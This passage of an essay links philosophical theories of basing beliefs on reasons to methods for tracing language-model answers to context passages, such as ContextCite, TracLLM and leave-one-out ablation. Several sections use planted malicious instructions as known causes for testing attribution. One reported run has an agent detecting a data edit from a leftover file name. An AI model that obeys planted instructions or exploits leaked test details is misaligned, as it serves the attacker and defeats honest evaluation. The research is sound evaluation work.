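
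A difficulty for such theories is that an event can match a disposition without manifesting it. In a case from Ernest Sosa, a demon who hates to see fragile things hit hard surfaces destroys a falling vase with a ray at the moment of impact. The vase shatters when it hits the surface, but the shattering doesn't manifest its fragility. Explaining why not may require the notion of nondeviant causation that the theory was meant to explain. Defenders can take manifestation as basic, as Turri does, or argue that treating basing as an instance of a much wider phenomenon is progress even without a definition. Blake-Turner notes that if manifesting the right disposition is enough to pick out someone's reason, the theory may no longer need causation.

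Sosa's vase illustrates a limit of repeated trials. Suppose we edit a hundred documents and a model changes its answer to match the edit in 95 cases. This is good evidence that the model is disposed to follow documents, but it doesn't show that this disposition produced its answer when the document was unedited and agreed with its memory.

Models may not have a very dependable disposition of this kind. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that language models were confident and accurate when given true evidence, but responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. Irrelevant evidence made them less confident and less accurate, although it should have had no effect. The models' responses therefore did not depend only on whether the text supported the answer.

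### Believing that the reason supports the conclusion

Ye thinks that the fault in a deviant chain lies in why the reason has its effect, and that we can't find it by examining the chain. On Ye's theory, a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes the belief and does so because the person believes that the reason supports it. The man in the tea case doesn't believe that seeing Sylvia supports the belief that his leg hurts, and Joe doesn't believe that being late supports the belief that he is running.

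The belief about support causes the reason to cause the conclusion, by making the reason able to trigger it. This kind of causing is common in machines. When a computer user presses a mouse button and something moves on the screen, the press triggers the movement, but the engineers who built the computer made it possible for the press to have this effect.

A simpler theory would treat the reason and the belief about support as two causes acting together. Ye rejects it because of a counterexample. Someone thinks that the room is hot and that this supports the conclusion that she is perspiring. The two thoughts excite her, the excitement makes her perspire, and she notices that she is perspiring. Her belief that she is perspiring isn't based on the heat, although both thoughts helped cause it.

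With a small change, this case also seems to count against Ye's own theory. Suppose the thought of heat excites her only because she believes that heat supports the conclusion. That belief now explains why the thought has its effect, as Ye requires, but the causal chain still runs through excitement and sweat. So the belief about support must make the reason effective in the right way, which raises the original problem again for that belief.

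The more familiar objection is that the theory is too demanding. Small children seem to base beliefs on what they see without having any beliefs about evidence. Subliminal messages cause Korcz's bar customers to believe that the bar sells pretzels, but the customers can't think that the messages support anything. Ye replies that a belief about support need not be explicit or use the word "evidence". If a two-year-old lacks even an implicit belief of this kind, Ye is willing to say that the child's beliefs are not properly based. A related worry is that a belief about support would need its own basis, and so on without end. Ye holds that the regress stops at basic rules such as modus ponens, which we can be justified in believing without a further reason.

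Some positions fall between requiring only causation and requiring a belief about evidence. Shea, in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, argues that a feeling that the conclusion follows is the mark of a genuine inference. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, outlines an unreflective way, which humans could share with other animals, of taking premises to support a conclusion. Either proposal would make the requirement easier to apply to a model. We could look for an internal signal that tracks whether a passage supports an answer and controls how much the passage affects it, rather than for a belief about evidence.

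Ye also distinguishes basing from proper basing, which requires a justified belief that the evidence supports the conclusion. For example, a detective might believe that John is the murderer because of strong evidence, but his only reason for thinking that the evidence supports this is a reading of tea leaves. His belief is based on good evidence but not properly based on it. A model could be in a similar position if it gave weight to a passage only because the passage looked official.

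### Five requirements on a test

We can infer requirements for a test of language models from these theories, though none of these philosophers proposes such a test. For example, suppose a tenant asks how much notice she must give before moving out, and the model answers "60 days" and cites a passage that says so.

| Requirement | Where it comes from | What the test should show | In the tenant's case |
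|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-making | McCain's second condition | Changing only the supporting content changes the answer | The passage now says 45 days, and so does the answer |
| Sufficiency | McCain's third condition | The evidence still produces the answer when other sources are unavailable | The model still answers "60 days" without the other passages and with its recall blocked |
| Direct route | McCain's first condition | The content matters even when we hold fixed whatever else the passage sets off | The answer follows the number while the recall that the state's name triggers stays fixed |
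| Stable disposition | Turri; Blake-Turner | The answer follows what the evidence says in many cases, and the model withdraws it when the evidence loses its force | A note says the rule no longer applies, and the model stops answering "60 days" |
| Represented support | Ye | An internal state registers that the evidence supports the answer, and the evidence has its effect because of that state | With the state disabled, the model still reads the passage but no longer relies on it |

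If we choose the supporting content carefully, difference-making already excludes the three deviant routes from the earlier examples. But a model that just copies the first number in whatever passage it receives can still meet the first three requirements. Its answer changes from 60 to 45 when the passage does, it needs no other source, and nothing comes between the number and the answer. If the tenant rents by the month and we add a sentence saying that such tenants need to give only 30 days' notice, the model will still say 60. Only the last two requirements would exclude this model, and we can test for a stable disposition just by varying the passages and questions.

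The last two requirements can also give different results when a model follows its evidence in every case tested but has no separate state that represents support. Turri's theory could count the model's answers as based on the evidence, while Ye's could not. A stable disposition is probably enough for someone who wants to predict a model's answers or correct them by correcting its documents. A represented support relation would matter more for explaining why the disposition exists and predicting whether it will hold for unfamiliar kinds of documents.

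### Whether a model can have a basis for its answers

Ye's theory mentions beliefs for both the conclusion and the support relation, so it applies to a model only if some of the model's internal states function as beliefs. Turri's account is easier to extend to systems without beliefs, and he sketches the extension without committing himself to it. He imagines a coffee machine that malfunctions and catches fire. The fire happens to boil the water, which drips through the filter and makes a perfect pot of coffee. We would not credit the machine, because the coffee doesn't manifest the features that normally let the machine make coffee. More generally, a system causes a result of some type nondeviantly when its causing the result manifests the features that enable it to produce results of that type in a normal environment.

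This repair requires no beliefs, but we do have to specify the type of result. If the type is "correct answer", the Kevlar answer is not deviant, because recalling Kwolek's birthplace is one of the features that enable a model to produce a correct answer. The answer is deviant if the type is "answer taken from the supplied documents", because recall is the wrong feature for producing that. A citation gives the reader reason to expect the second type.

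Some researchers apply the language of reasons to the inside of a network. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, treat each neuron as a reason that speaks for or against propositions with a certain strength. They run the network on a set of inputs and record the neuron's activation on each one. To update on the neuron, they multiply the probability of each input by *e* raised to the neuron's activation on it, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one. The strength with which the neuron speaks for a proposition A is

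strength = ½ log (odds of A after the update ÷ odds of A before it)

For example, suppose two of four equally likely images show the digit 3. If a neuron has an activation of 2 on those two images and 0 on the others, the update raises the probability of a 3 from 0.5 to about 0.88. This multiplies the odds by *e*², so the neuron supports "the image shows a 3" with strength 1.

Hornischer and Leitgeb then tested this reading on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which classified sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative. In the last layer, they found the five neurons that counted most strongly toward a positive classification and pushed their activations far in the opposite direction. They also set the five that counted most strongly against it to their average values. This reversed 97.9 percent of the model's correct positive classifications, and a similar intervention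 reversed 98.6 percent of its correct negative ones.

These neurons clearly make a difference to the verdict, but they sit right before the output, so they may encode the verdict the model has already reached and not its grounds for it. The definition of strength can't rule this out, because it needs only a list of numbers. By the same formula, a thermometer's readings across the year would be strong evidence for "it is summer", even if nobody had based a belief on them. The method finds what a neuron is evidence for. It doesn't show whether the model relies on that evidence in the right way, and the theory of reasons that Hornischer and Leitgeb use is not a theory of basing.

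Being good at solving problems doesn't answer that question either. An OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, but Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, published that July, still called the science of AI reasoning far from settled. In *“Reasoning” Models, Philosophy of Inference, and Artificial Epistemic Agency*, a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, the speaker objects that researchers have mostly studied faithfulness as a pattern of inputs and outputs. Philosophers have instead tended to think of inference as drawing a conclusion because of how one interprets the evidence. The speaker grants that this tradition may demand too much thought of a reasoner, but recommends it to engineers who want to build agents that better judge their own reliability. In the table's terms, behavioral research covers difference-making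 and disposition, while the philosophical tradition requires something like represented support.

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, applies the basing relation to language models and concludes that their outputs systematically lack it. He uses words like "grounded" and "coherent" to describe what a system does, so he doesn't need to decide whether it has experiences or beliefs. In his experiments, models recommended changes to a program or a training setup and explained why the changes should help. When they optimized compiled code, their recommendations succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right, and only 41 percent of the explanations matched what happened. When they tuned the settings of a training run, 90 percent of the explanations were right, but only 60 percent of the recommendations worked. Chacón Sartori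 takes both gaps as signs that the recommendations are not based on the explanations.

A person can act on a false belief and succeed, or act on a true one and fail, so a mismatch between a model's explanation and the result of its recommendation doesn't show that the recommendation had some other basis. In one of Chacón Sartori's cases, a model recommended a change to a program, saying it would reduce cache misses, which are delays in fetching data from memory. The change did speed up the program, but for another reason. The model may still have recommended it because of the mistaken explanation, just as a juror may convict a guilty man because of his face. To find out, Chacón Sartori would have to change the explanation and see whether the recommendation changes too.

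## Removing or rewriting the cited evidence

The simplest way to find out whether a passage made a difference to an answer is to take the passage away and run the model again. Researchers call this leave-one-out ablation. We split the context C into pieces s₁, s₂ and so on, which may be sentences, paragraphs or whole documents. For a response R to a question Q, the leave-one-out score of piece sᵢ is

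score(sᵢ) = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without sᵢ, Q)

After the deletion, we recompute the probability of the original answer rather than having the model write a new one.

Suppose a building has twenty meeting rooms, and a memo from this morning puts Thursday's budget meeting in room 14. With the memo in its context, a model gives "room 14" a probability of 0.95. Without the memo, it has to guess among the twenty rooms, so the probability is 0.05. Removing the memo lowers the log-probability by 2.94, from −0.05 to −3.00, so the memo made the answer nineteen times as probable.

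Some methods instead use the logit, the logarithm of the odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)). The logit of 0.95 is 2.94 and the logit of 0.05 is −2.94, so the same deletion lowers the logit by 5.89. The two measures differ most when the probability is near 1. If a second memo raised the probability from 0.95 to 0.99, the log-probability would rise by only 0.04 but the logit would rise by 1.65, because the odds go from 19 to 99.

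The model could not have known the room from training. When it does know a fact, a low score is harder to interpret.

### Scoring many sentences at once

Leave-one-out needs one run of the model for every piece, plus one for the full context. In one of the datasets that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used, the context is a Wikipedia article with 166 sentences on average. Their method, ContextCite, gets by with fewer runs:

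1. Split the context into sentences and keep the model's original response.
2. Pick a random subset of the sentences, with even odds of keeping each one, and delete the rest. Do this 32 times or more.
3. For each shortened context, compute the probability of the original response and convert it to a logit.
4. Fit a linear formula to the results, logit ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if it was missing.
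5. Use the weight wᵢ as the score of sentence i.

Step 3 uses logits because a weighted sum can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. Step 4 uses LASSO, a kind of regression that penalizes large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. Few runs are enough for the same reason, since the number needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the response, and the effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

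Cohen-Wang and colleagues judge such scores by two measures. The top-k log-probability drop is the fall in the response's log-probability when we delete the k highest-scoring sentences. In the meeting example, a method that ranks the memo first has a top-1 drop of 2.94, compared with about zero for a method that ranks the lunch menu first. The linear datamodeling score depends on all the scores, including the low ones. We draw new random subsets of the context and, for each subset, add up the scores of its sentences. We then use a rank correlation to compare the order of these totals with the order of the response's actual probabilities given each subset. If three subsets have totals of 5, 3 and 1 and the response has probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the orders match and the correlation is 1.

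The ContextCite paper tested the method on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With only 32 runs per response, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity on these measures. Attention weights came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini, so they are not a dependable substitute.

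Hidden instructions offer a more independent check, because the researchers plant the cause themselves. ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90 percent of 20 handwritten attacks and 85 percent of 22 machine-optimized ones. In one apparent miss, Phi-3-mini refused to summarize an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a war protester who set himself on fire, not to the planted text. The model refused to discuss that sentence even without the planted text, so the score was probably right and the researchers had been wrong about the cause.

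### Faster methods and duplicate evidence

ContextCite still takes 32 times as much computation as writing the response. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) returns to leave-one-out and speeds it up in three ways. It reuses stored computations for the text before the deleted piece, which is the same in every run. It scores whole paragraphs first, then scores single sentences only in the paragraphs that matter. It also uses a smaller model from the same family in place of the large one. Together these shortcuts made scoring more than 300 times faster for a 70-billion-parameter model, so scoring a response took about a thirtieth of the time needed to write it. Fast scoring is useful partly because developers can use the drop after removal as a reward in training.

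The scores of an 8-billion-parameter stand-in correlated at 0.94 with those of the large model. But the stand-in may not show what the large model based its answer on. Small models tend to remember fewer facts, so the stand-in may depend on a passage for an answer that the large model recalled. A high correlation over a whole dataset doesn't rule this out for a particular answer.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) deals with overdetermination. If two memos both put the meeting in room 14, deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged, so leave-one-out gives both a score of about zero. We could instead give the model each memo alone and measure how probable the answer is, but this fails when one memo puts the meeting in the Cedar Room and another gives the Cedar Room's number as 14, because neither memo is enough alone.

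The table compares three scores in these two situations, assuming that the answer has a probability of 0.95 when the model has enough evidence and 0.05 when it doesn't.

| Score for each memo | Either memo is enough | The answer needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in logit when we delete only this memo | 0 | 5.89 |
| Probability of the answer with this memo alone | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Weight in a linear fit to all four combinations | 2.94 | 2.94 |

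The last row is the average logit over the combinations that include the memo minus the average over those that leave it out. The weights are the same in both situations, so a linear score doesn't distinguish a memo that duplicates the other from one that supplies half of the needed evidence. The fit is also inaccurate. When either memo is enough, it predicts a probability of 0.81 with one memo and 0.19 with none. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear formula to fail when many sentences contain the same information, and they suggest testing it on a few deletions not used in the fit.

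TracLLM can score a passage by its Shapley value, which is the average effect of adding it to the context over all the orders in which the passages could be added. Computing this for hundreds of passages takes too long, so TracLLM divides the context into groups, scores them, keeps the K highest-scoring ones, cuts those in half and repeats until each group holds one passage. It also averages only the largest fifth of a passage's effects, because the second half of a two-part proof has a large effect only when the first half is already there. Wang and colleagues prove that the method finds the responsible passages in the two situations in the table, provided K is at least the number of those passages. In one situation the output appears exactly when all of them are present, and in the other exactly when at least one is, though real contexts can mix the two.

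*TracLLM* tested its method by planting malicious instructions in long documents, five times in each. Between 94 and 98 percent of the passages TracLLM picked out were planted, compared with 72 to 90 percent for ContextCite and 17 to 21 percent for leave-one-out. But giving the model each passage alone did almost exactly as well as TracLLM in about a hundredth of the time. Each planted instruction was enough on its own to produce the output, so a method that handles combinations of passages was hardly necessary for these tests. *AttnTrace*, also from 2025, traces outputs through attention weights and reports better accuracy than earlier methods.

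None of these shortcuts guarantees scores close to the true leave-one-out values for a real model. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove such a guarantee in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, under an assumption they call stability. They assign each piece of context a variable that runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully masked), and treat the log-probability of the response as a smooth function of these variables. We can write such a function as the sum of a constant, terms that involve one variable, terms that multiply two variables, and so on. Stability means the higher-order terms shrink fast, so interactions among many pieces add little.

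For a stable model, their algorithm estimates every leave-one-out value to within an error proportional to ε, with probability 0.99. It turns the dials in random directions, estimates the values for all the pieces at once, and then computes the few most uncertain ones exactly. The number of runs is proportional to √log(1/ε) ÷ ε. For ε = 0.1, this is about 15 times a constant, whether the context has a thousand pieces or a million. They also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor.

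There is little evidence so far that real models are stable. Liaw and colleagues tested a billion-parameter model on one prompt with twelve short news items. The seventh item contained the answer, so they computed its effect exactly and left it in place while they sketched the other eleven. The higher-order terms shrank, but only among items that had little to do with the answer. They call the experiments extremely minimal. The guarantee also covers only the accuracy of leave-one-out values, so two duplicate memos would still get scores of zero.

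### What rewriting can rule out

A more accurate estimate of a deletion's effect doesn't help if deletion is the wrong test. In the Kevlar case, a passage that named Stephanie Kwolek triggered the model's memory of her birthplace. Deleting the passage removes her name, so the probability of "New Kensington" could fall from 0.95 to 0.05, and the passage would score as high as the memo. We could instead delete only the sentence about her birthplace and find that the model still gives the same answer. But if the passage reads "Stephanie Kwolek, born in New Kensington, invented Kevlar", deleting that sentence also removes her name.

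Suppose we change "New Kensington" to "Pittsburgh" and leave everything else as it was. Kwolek's name still triggers recall, so a model that recalls her birthplace will answer "New Kensington", while a model that takes it from the passage will answer "Pittsburgh". Recall can't easily produce "Pittsburgh", because the model didn't learn that she was born there. Rewriting therefore lets us test for a particular new answer, whereas with deletion we only learn that the old answer has become less likely, which can happen for many reasons.

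One of those other reasons is an instruction to answer only from the retrieved text. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a small system with this instruction. When the text was off topic, the system declined to answer in all 147 runs, even though it could clearly have recalled some of the facts. If we deleted the relevant passage in such a system, the answer would disappear whether the model had read it there or had recalled it and needed the passage only to satisfy the instruction. Changing the fact in the passage would distinguish these two cases.

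Deletion and rewriting can also disagree in the opposite direction. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four models a one-sentence document and asked for the capital of France. The models answered "Paris" both when the document gave the capital as Paris and when it was about snow on the hills, so by the deletion test the true document made no difference. When the document gave the capital as Tokyo, the models answered "Tokyo" in more than nine runs out of ten, as their instructions required. Rewriting therefore shows that these models follow the document when it conflicts with their own knowledge. As with Sosa's vase, it doesn't show which of the two supplied "Paris" when they agreed.

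### Whether answers follow the edited evidence

Zhang and Li (2026) used both kinds of edit in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, which tests AI agents that analyze biological data. They took 18 questions about gene activity in single cells and made several versions of each data file. In one version they removed the evidence, for instance by deleting the gene in question. In another they reversed it, for instance by moving the gene's activity to a different type of cell. In a third they made changes that should not affect the answer, such as reordering the cells. Before running the agents, they chose a statistic that determines the answer to each question, then recomputed it on every file to confirm that the edit had worked. They also cleaned the files' metadata, because one agent had discovered an edit from a file name left in a header.

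Agents using Claude models answered 95 percent of the questions correctly with the data and 83 percent without it. Zhang and Li count a correct answer as grounded only if the agent also changes or qualifies it when the evidence is missing, and switches to the answer that reversed evidence supports. Only 41 percent of the answers passed. When Zhang and Li hid the gene names on ten of the tasks, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58 to 93 percent. The agents could evidently follow the data, but their knowledge of the named genes interfered.

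In one run, Zhang and Li deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data. The agent noticed that it was missing and chose it anyway, because it was the only option left. Such an answer stays the same after the deletion but may still depend on the remaining data, which can rule out the other options. Reversing the evidence might well change the answer, so a test that only deletes evidence would miss this kind of dependence.

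Zhang and Li also prove that a single run can't settle the question, even with a full record of the agent's steps. Any such record could come from two agents that respond differently when the evidence is edited. The proof covers only the actions and outputs that an outside evaluator can see, so it leaves open what someone might learn from the model's internal states.

In experiments with ordinary text, the rates at which models adopt false statements have varied widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 percent. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changed one assertion inside a longer passage and measured how often a model gave up an answer it had got right without documents.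 On a set of trivia questions, GPT-5.6 adopted the false answer about 20 percent of the time when told to put the documents first even if they seemed mistaken, and about 8 percent of the time when allowed to prefer its own knowledge. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were about 16 and 6 percent.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of questions, since Zhou and colleagues counted only those whose answers the model already knew. This is probably not the main reason, because in Jeripity Venkata's experiment four of the five models followed the false sentence at least 94 percent of the time even on the best-known facts. I suspect the surrounding text matters more. The rest of a longer passage may still fit the original answer, while a bare sentence contains nothing that conflicts with the edit.

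Jeripity Venkata gives the same explanation for an older disagreement between two studies. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages and found that models still gave the answers they had learned in training about 47 percent of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent false passages, and models followed them about 96 percent of the time. So a model that ignores a clumsy edit may have processed the passage well enough to detect that something was wrong. Anyone who changes a birth year should also change the ages and dates that depend on it.

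Other documents can also support the old answer, so rewriting one of several agreeing passages has the same weakness as deleting one. Changing all of them fixes this. In the small system from *In RAG We Trust?*, corrupted passages fooled the model 36 percent of the time when there was one such passage, 54 percent when there were two and 72 percent when there were three.

A model might also change its answer whenever the text changes, even if the meaning stays the same. Paraphrases test for this because they should not change the answer. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) reports that an agent responded correctly to 92 percent of paraphrases but only 69 percent of edits that changed the meaning, so it missed real changes more often than it reacted wrongly to paraphrases.

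### Damaged text and circular measures

Deletion can change the meaning of the sentences that remain. In "The Leeds office closes in May. The York office is moving. It will reopen in June," deleting the second sentence makes "it" refer to the Leeds office. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and ContextCite makes it worse by deleting about half of the sentences at a time, which leaves text unlike anything a retriever would supply. Liaw and colleagues instead mask pieces inside the attention heads, which keeps every word in its place, but this masking may put the model into internal states that no ordinary text would produce.

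A control can show how much of an effect comes from the damage. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) removes the cited items from a database in one condition and the same number of uncited items in another, and attributes the difference in accuracy to what the cited items contain. *CUE-R* (2026) also replaces a passage with another on the same topic that doesn't support the answer. In the painkiller case, a passage changed the answer only through its length and position. Replacing it with another of the same length would leave the answer at "4 grams" and show that the content had no effect.

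Deleting a source can fail to show that a statement depends on it when that statement follows from an earlier one in the response. Suppose a response reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", and only the birth year comes from the context. ContextCite keeps the first sentence in place when it scores the second, so deleting the source barely changes the probability of "34". We could find the dependence by testing whether the birth year depends on the source and then whether the age depends on the birth year, or by having the model write the whole response again without the source.

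The measures for comparing these methods also favor some of them by design. Leave-one-out gets the largest possible top-1 drop by definition. The linear datamodeling score adds up sentence scores, as ContextCite's linear formula does. Liu and colleagues treat leave-one-out as the correct answer and rate every other method by how well it finds the same sources, but Wang and colleagues report that leave-one-out misses most planted instructions. Planted text gives researchers a cause they know in advance, but leave-one-out was bound to fail on five copies of one instruction. If a passage only triggered recall, every deletion-based measure would still favor a method that scored it highly.

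### How far these tests meet the five requirements

Rewriting a passage directly tests whether its supporting content makes a difference to the answer, because the edit changes little else. Deleting a passage tests only whether the passage as a whole makes a difference. Running the model with one passage at a time comes close to testing whether that passage is sufficient, but the model can still use its memory unless, as in the meeting room example, it has nothing to remember. Rewriting also gives some evidence that the passage affects the answer directly rather than by triggering recall, because the name that triggers recall stays in the text. However, the edit might also change what the model recalls.

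Making different kinds of edits to many passages can test whether a model consistently follows the evidence it cites, especially if some edits change whom a rule covers but leave its numbers alone. No edit to the text can show that an internal state represents whether the evidence supports the answer, because a model without such a state could still follow its evidence every time.

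## When the model already knew the answer

If a model can answer without a passage, removing the passage reveals little about whether the model used it. In the Berlin example, deleting the first document lowers the probability of the answer only from 0.99 to 0.98, and deleting an unrelated page about pruning roses might lower it just as much. The drop would be this small whether the model ignored the document or used it but also knew the answer already.

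### Two causes that are each enough

Suppose, to simplify, that the model answers "Berlin" if it has the document, the memory or both, but not if it has neither (a logical OR). We count the outcome as 1 when the model answers "Berlin" and 0 when it doesn't. With both sources, the outcome is 1. Removing either one alone leaves it at 1, so leave-one-out gives each source a score of zero. Taken at face value, these scores mean that neither source caused the answer.

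Shapley values avoid this result because they average each cause's effect over every order in which the causes could be added. The document raises the outcome from 0 to 1 if it is added first, and changes nothing if it is added after the memory. Its average effect is therefore (1 + 0) ÷ 2, or ½, and the same calculation gives ½ for the memory.

When two documents both name the capital and the model never learned it, either document is enough for the model to answer, as with the two memos about room 14, so each has a Shapley value of ½. If the model remembers the capital, its memory is a third sufficient cause. Each of the three comes first in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of ⅓.

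| Sufficient causes | What we can remove | Leave-one-out score of each document | Shapley value of each document |
|---|---|---|---|
| One document and memory | Both | 0 | ½ |
| Two documents | Both | 0 | ½ |
| Two documents and memory | All three | 0 | ⅓ |
| Two documents and memory | Only the documents | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the usual situation, because we can remove documents from the context but not what the model learned in training. The outcome is then 1 even with an empty context, so the documents' Shapley values add up to zero. Shapley values solve the problem of duplicate passages, but not the problem of a model that can answer without the documents. Like ContextCite's weights, they also give two duplicate passages the same scores as two passages that are both needed.

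Kernel SHAP, a standard way to estimate Shapley values for many sources, fits the same kind of linear formula as ContextCite but gives some shortened contexts more weight than others. With ten sources, a context that keeps one of them gets 70 times the weight of a context that keeps five. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the two methods, ContextCite, which weights contexts equally, found sources whose removal had larger effects, especially with only a few runs.

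The ContextCite paper also accepts that its method can give a low score to a source that supports the statement. It calls this potentially unintuitive but not an error, because a model that already knows a fact may not rely on the context for it. That defense works only if the model did ignore the source, which the low score can't show.

To measure how much an answer depends on the model's memory, we would have to disable that memory, and nobody knows exactly which parts of the model hold it. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) compares two ways to trace a prediction to stored knowledge, one that looks for the training examples responsible and one that looks for the neurons. The two methods gave different explanations of the same predictions, and the researchers could remove most of the neurons in the MLP blocks without changing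 the predictions much.

### Adding memory instead of removing it

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, took the opposite approach and added knowledge to the weights. They fine-tuned models on cybersecurity texts with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They could then score the same passages for the same question before and after the model learned the material. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions asked without context from 42.2 to 76.6 percent for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8 to 96.8 percent for Qwen3 8B.

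The questions come from WMDP-Cyber++, their data set of 1,987 items. Each question has a context with six segments. Three come from the texts used for fine-tuning, so their content should also be in the fine-tuned model's weights. The other three come from texts not used for fine-tuning. GPT-4o chose the most relevant segments of each kind and combined the six into one smooth document, with markers showing where each came from.

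Trinh and colleagues tested ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley on the two 8-billion-parameter models and on Qwen3 32B. The first three score a segment by how it changes the probability of the response. TokenShapley compares the model's internal state at each word of the response with its states at the words of the context, and divides the credit among the closest matches.

They first tested the models that had not seen the fine-tuning texts, measuring how much of the accuracy gained from the context depended on the top-ranked segments. On Qwen3 32B, keeping only TracLLM's top three segments preserved the whole gain, but removing them lost only 44 percent of it. The remaining segments could evidently compensate for much of the loss, so the contexts already overdetermined the answers to some extent before fine-tuning added knowledge to the weights.

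They then compared each method's rankings before and after fine-tuning. They measured how much the two rankings overlapped in their top segment, top two, top three and so on, with each comparison counting half as much as the one before. Identical rankings would score 1, and two random orderings of six segments would score about 0.3 on average. The scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, so the lowest were close to chance.

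The results show that the methods' scores depend on what the model has already learned as well as on the passage, but they don't show whether the new rankings are wrong. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the methods are unfaithful when the context overlaps with what the model has learned. They argue that a segment that contributes to an answer still contributes after the model has learned the same information, so a faithful method should keep its ranking. But the fine-tuned model may recall the answer without using the segment, in which case a faithful method should lower the segment's score.

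A further experiment tested whether the scores could reveal which segments the model already had in its weights. The researchers used each method's scores to label segments as new or already known, assuming that removing a segment has little effect if the weights already cover it. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, for example, a segment counted as new if it received more than an equal share of the credit. Guessing would get half of the labels right, and the best result was 0.52, from TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B. Moving the threshold did not help on either of the 8-billion-parameter models.

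The design makes success very unlikely, though. This experiment used only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without context and the original model got wrong. The fine-tuned model could therefore answer every question from memory, so even a segment it had never seen was redundant if it only supported that answer. An irrelevant segment would also get a low score and the label for stored knowledge. The labels themselves record whether a segment came from the fine-tuning texts, not whether the model used it. So the result shows that a segment's score doesn't reveal its origin, but a method could pass this test and still fail to identify which source produced the answer.

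### How far fine-tuning resembles ordinary knowledge

Trinh and colleagues chose fine-tuning because the companies that release these models don't publish their training data, and because it let them check that the models had learned the material. Fine-tuning also lets us compare how a model handles the same question before and after. If we instead compared a question about Berlin with one about an obscure town, the questions would differ in many ways besides what the model remembers.

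Fine-tuned knowledge may still work differently from knowledge of the German capital. "Berlin" appears in a model's training data on a very large number of pages, in many languages and wordings. The cybersecurity models were trained on one collection in three passes, and half of each test context came from that same collection. A few familiar words may therefore have been enough to trigger recall of the rest of a passage, as in the Kevlar case.

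Fine-tuning can also change how a model processes technical text in general, and rankings might shift for that reason alone. A model fine-tuned on unrelated text would be a useful control. The untuned models had also already learned some of the material, since they answered about half of the questions correctly without context, though some of those answers were presumably lucky. Trinh and colleagues recommend repeating the tests with other kinds and settings of fine-tuning. The exact figures could well change, but their more general point, that deleting a passage from the context doesn't remove it from the model's memory, applies however the knowledge got into the weights.

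### Both at work, or one on standby

The OR covers two situations that we need to separate. In the first, called overdetermination, the model reads "Berlin" in the document and also recalls it, and both contribute to the answer. In the second, which writers on causation call preemption, recall supplies the answer, but the document would have supplied it if recall had failed. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) illustrates preemption with Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, so we say that Suzy broke it, even though Billy's rock would have broken it otherwise.

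The equation "the bottle breaks if Suzy or Billy throws" is true whether one rock hits first or both hit at once. Halpern and Pearl conclude more generally that to argue that one potential cause produced an effect and another didn't, we need a variable whose value depends on which one produced it. In court, that variable might be the side from which a bullet entered the body.

For the Berlin answer, we can add a variable for each route. *Document* is 1 if the document names Berlin as the capital, and *memory* is 1 if the weights hold the fact. *Reading* is 1 if the model gets "Berlin" from the document, and *recall* is 1 if it gets "Berlin" from its weights. In both situations, recall equals memory, and the model answers "Berlin" if reading or recall is 1. Only the rule for reading differs:

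- when both are at work, reading = document;
- when the document is on standby, reading = document and not recall.

The standby rule isn't far-fetched, since some networks contain backup components that start to contribute only when others fail.

McCain's definition of an actual cause, which he takes from Woodward, lets us change the other direct causes of the answer as long as the answer stays the same while the document is present. Recall is the only such cause outside the document's route. When the model both recalls the answer and reads it in the document, we can set recall to 0 and the model still answers "Berlin". If we then remove the document, it no longer does, so the definition correctly counts the document as an actual cause.

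But the document also passes the test when it is only a backup to recall. If we set recall to 0, the model starts using the document and still answers "Berlin", so the test allows the change. Removing the document then removes the answer, and the test counts the document as a cause even though the model wasn't using it until we turned recall off.

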